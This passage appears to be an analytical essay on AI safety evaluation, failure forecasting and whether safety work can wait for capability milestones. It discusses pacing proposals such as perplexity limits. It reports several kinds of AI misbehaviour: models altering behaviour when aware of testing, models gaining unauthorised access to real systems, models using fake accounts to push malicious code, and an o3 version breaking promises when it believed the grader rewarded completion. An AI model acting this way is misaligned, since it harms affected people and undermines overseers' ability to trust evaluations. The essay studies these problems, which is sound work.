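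That is close to the worst case, because suspicion completely changes what this model does. If suspicion had no effect on its behaviour, all 100 scenarios would count in full. So the important measure is how much suspicion affects behaviour, which the 96 per cent figure does not show.

In Anthropic's own audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model scored how far the audited model's awareness of being tested had shaped its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier Anthropic models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

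A model that suspects a test does not thereby show bad intent, since the scenarios often are tests and a well-meaning model could notice this too. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a scenario. Its researchers saw metagaming increase in capability tests and games as well as in alignment tests. They write that it "does not in itself cause harm", though a model would need it to get round safeguards.

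Good test results are hard to interpret when a model is aware that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges, as cheema notes, that this awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety, but it still rated the risk from Mythos 5.2's misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in an independent review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity exercise. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

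A model might also behave worse if it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. They may have treated real targets as part of the exercise.

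### Forecasting rare failures

Some forecasts have done well. Developers may test a model on a few thousand queries, while users send it billions a day, so a failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to use a small test to estimate how likely such failures are.

They don't record only whether a query produced a harmful answer. They estimate the probability $p$ that it would, which may be tiny but is rarely zero, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, that rises with $p$. Let $Q_\psi(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high values, suggests that for large $n$

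$$Q_\psi(n) \approx c + k \log n,$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Here is how it works with invented figures:

| Queries at least this dangerous | Chance of a harmful answer | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
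| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The number of zeros in the odds falls by one third between the first two rows, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that it falls by one third again at each further step, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. A developer who had never seen a harmful answer would learn that the most dangerous of 100,000 queries had about a 1 in 60 chance of producing one.

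The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast how likely the most dangerous of 90,000 queries was to produce such instructions, and 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the settings they tested, 72 per cent did. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give developers false confidence.

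They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which it could seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast its highest probability of picking the bad option across many system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular use. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They warn that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

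The researchers checked these predictions against larger sets of queries. In terms of Yudkowsky's two barrels, though, they were predicting what someone would find by drawing more balls from barrel A. The model stays the same, and Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later ones come from the same distribution. They did not test what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions. The method is therefore little help in predicting how the same AI would behave with more intelligence or new options.

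### Following one model through training

Højmark and colleagues address that question more directly, because they compared earlier and later versions of one model. They measured "reward-seeking", the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for the grader's reward behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

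The researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The difference in how often they broke the promise shows how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

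The versions came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. Choices of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties. The researchers had also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party every time on short programming tasks.

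The researchers found the increase in o3 by studying a run that had already happened, and they had not forecast it. They do expect reward-seeking to grow in future models, because pleasing the grader works in many different training environments and developers are doing more reinforcement learning.

Researchers can check this on new training runs. If it holds, builders could foresee at least one dangerous trait of a mature agent. They still might not foresee what the agent would do to get its reward, just as Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without being able to predict its moves.

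### More capable agents

All these models are less advanced than the mature agents Yudkowsky had in mind, and people could still correct them after most of the failures. One example is the set of incidents in which Claude models reached real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it discovered only in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes that followed and attributes the incidents, and the one in AISI's exercise, partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in reports on its models before it knew about the incidents.

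Developers also rely on experience with older models when they judge newer ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such experience as one of several arguments that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists among the limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Tests of the older models cannot settle how large such a change would be.

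A record of corrected failures can include only the failures that somebody found, so it can't show that developers could correct every failure. The surprises in current models also don't show that a mature agent must have a disastrous unforeseen maximum. A model that cheats on a programming task has found an option its testers overlooked, but it lacks the range of options that makes the smile-maximising AI dangerous.

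## Does this mean that safety work cannot wait for capability milestones?

Yudkowsky does not say in his 2015 entry when safety work should start. Someone could accept the whole entry and still prefer to wait for a capability milestone, an observable AI achievement that would signal the time to begin. The case against waiting comes from other texts and combines two separate arguments, one about what builders can learn by watching an AI and one about how much warning they will get.

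### Problems that builders must find in advance

Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* defends looking for safety problems by analysis, before anyone has observed them. Some context disasters appear only after an AI passes a threshold of ability, when it may be too late to correct them. Testing the AI and inspecting its thoughts will not reveal all of them earlier, so builders have to work out in advance what could go wrong.

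Suppose everyone knew that AI would cross the threshold on 1 January 2040. Builders would still have to finish their analysis by the end of 2039, but if it took five years, they could wait until the start of 2035 to begin. The argument therefore sets a deadline for the work without showing that anyone must start now.

Arbital adds that one real treacherous turn among all those proposed would be enough to make the point. That justifies looking for problems, but it doesn't show which of the proposed problems are real. Arbital found no real arguments against the method in the literature, though it expected critics to call it too pessimistic or out of touch with reality. Its main reply is that prominent people are on record as far too optimistic. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence that analysis will identify the right dangers.

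### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky made the argument about timing in an October 2017 essay predicting that AGI would have no fire alarm. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In related experiments, a student alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent.

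Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they try to seem calm while checking whether others are worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be open to dispute, like the smoke.

He also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. By his account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the Wright brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

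Yudkowsky chose these stories because the forecasters overestimated how long progress would take, so the stories can't show how often experts make that mistake. Even an ideal forecaster would sometimes make it. One reader of the essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before each roll, you should expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even when the next roll will be a 1.

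People have also predicted that AI would advance faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades public predictions, had settled five predictions by September 2026. Four had failed, including predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks "the loudest public predictions", so its sample is probably no more representative than Yudkowsky's.

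He grants that people who called flight decades away were sometimes right, and his argument doesn't require that experts usually see an invention coming too late. But an expert thinks "I don't see how to do it" both fifty years before an invention and two years before, so the expert makes the same forecast in both cases.

Forecasts can also depend heavily on wording. In a survey Yudkowsky cites, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Researchers who were asked about automating every occupation gave an even chance within 121 years. Another reader suggested that the second group gave a later date to be consistent with their earlier answers about particular occupations. Whatever the reason, estimates that differ this much are too unreliable to plan a research programme around.

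### How much warning is enough?

Someone who plans to wait needs to know how long the gap between the milestone and the danger will be. Suppose safety research takes five years, and the gap is equally likely to be two, four, six or eight years. Waiting fails if the gap is two or four years, so it fails half the time, even though the average gap is five years.

The milestone might also come after the danger, if AI becomes dangerous in a way nobody was monitoring. Suppose a fifth possibility, as likely as each of the others, is that the milestone comes two years too late.

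| When research starts | Chance of failure if the milestone always comes first | Chance of failure if it may come two years late |
|---|---|---|
| At the milestone | 50% | 60% |
| Three years before the milestone | 0% | 20% |
| Three years before, but early work is half as useful | 25% | 40% |

In the last row, each year of work before the milestone counts as only half a year. Starting early still halves the chance of failure if the milestone always comes first. Nobody can plan to start three years before an event whose date they don't know, so in practice starting early means starting now.

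Faster research would help with a short gap. If the research took only one year, waiting for the milestone would succeed in all four original cases. It would still fail in the fifth, because nobody would have started before the danger arrived.

### What the forecasting record shows

Scoring predictions that people wrote down beforehand is a fairer test than citing famous anecdotes. Todd (2026) did this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* for 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had also predicted 23 per cent on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 per cent a year early.

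Many of the forecasts may have been wrong for the same reason, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent can take as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, because both are doublings. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

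Not every forecast was too slow, either. The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. A forecast like that would be marked wrong on a site that grades by deadline, but it would still have been useful to someone planning safety research.

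The order of events was also surprising. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. He had thought there might be a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having original insights. Anyone waiting for a FrontierMath score above 90 per cent to signal that AI would soon solve famous open problems would have had almost no warning.

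An impressive milestone may also reveal little about AI's effects elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knew of no direct practical implications of the 372 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. One result speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but he doesn't expect anyone to deploy the new algorithm soon. He does think people who understood the papers' ideas could eventually put some of them to practical use.

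Some measures of progress are more regular. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, its developers train it to predict text. Its "pretraining loss" measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. If the text consists of $N$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^L$. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

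In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. He expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). A trend like this could help builders predict how strong a future model will be, but not what it will do.

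### The case for waiting

Early safety work may address the wrong kind of AI. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) recalls the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who worked hard to learn how to phrase requests to get better results from language models. Within a couple of years, models understood plain requests well enough that the skill had little value. Safety methods designed around the weaknesses of one generation of models could also lose most of their value.

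A comment on Arbital's methodology page raises a different difficulty, which is that nobody has explicitly modelled some of the proposed problems. One example is the worry that people don't understand how an AI should reason about itself. The commenter writes that no one has clearly described a "capability state", a particular set of abilities, in which this lack of understanding would lead to catastrophe. Such a description would help to show that the problem could be critical and what exactly it was. Without one, researchers can hardly tell whether they are making progress.

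Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) gives a more general reason to leave later problems to later people. Only people alive before AI's first great change can work on that change, but people who come after it can work on the ones that follow. More of them will probably be paying attention to AI, they may have AI systems that can do enormous amounts of research, and they will know more about what they are facing.

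This is a good reason to postpone some problems, but Forethought accepts that others need an early start. On one path it describes, superintelligent AI arrives suddenly in a world much like today's. Making the first such systems safe would then be the first problem, and nobody could leave it to people in the future. Getting help from AI also depends on having AI that researchers can trust with safety research.

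In his essay, Yudkowsky suggests that people who plan to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can, assuming AGI will resemble current technology, and publish it even if it isn't good enough. He also asks those who would wait to name the signal they are waiting for, say how much time it would leave, and list the work that should start only then. That request seems fair, as does the commenter's request that people who warn of a problem describe the abilities that would make it dangerous.

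### Safeguards that depend on a threshold

Waiting to do research is different from waiting to apply a safeguard. A company could develop a monitoring system now and switch it on only when its models reach a certain level of ability. It could also agree to stop at that level until it had a working monitoring system.

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described an admittedly made-up scenario in which the heads of major AI research groups were still writing articles against worrying about extinction when AGI was nearly ready. In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were instead asking for limits, without having needed a universally accepted alarm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In the invented example, slowing AI enough to add two years to every gap would cut the chance that waiting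 fails from one half to one quarter, provided the milestone always came first.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more detailed proposals in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects a general pause but recommends laws on risk assessment, testing and evaluators who work inside companies, and "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow.

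The wait begins when a new model is ready, so nobody has to know in advance which of its abilities might be dangerous. Evaluators could run existing tests in 90 days, but that is only about a twentieth of the five years in the example and hardly enough time to develop a new theory of what to test for. The safeguard therefore depends on researchers developing the tests and the theory behind them before the model is ready.

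In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. The proposal has no fixed waiting period. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen if a lab broke it.

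If every lab stopped at the milestone until the research was finished, a short gap would no longer matter. Starting the research late would cause years of delay, but not a disaster. In the invented example, the chance of failure would fall to zero if the milestone always came first, and to 20 per cent if it might come too late. The remaining risk is that the labs have put the limit in the wrong place or are measuring the wrong thing.

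Perplexity has several weaknesses as the measure. One is that it depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on it is 4. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its perplexity is 2. The second model looks much closer to the limit, although both predict the word equally well.

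A lab could also manipulate its model's perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z occurred, so its perplexity would understate its ability. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing AI.

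Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf. He values loss as a research tool but objects that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. His figures, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

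Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking grow during reinforcement learning. A badly chosen limit could thus make this dangerous property more common while appearing to slow progress. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

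These additions would catch some abilities that loss misses. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. An advantage is that nobody needs to name the dangerous ability beforehand. But if the AI will turn harmful only once it gains new options, builders could meet the monitoring requirement, raise the limit, and give it those options.
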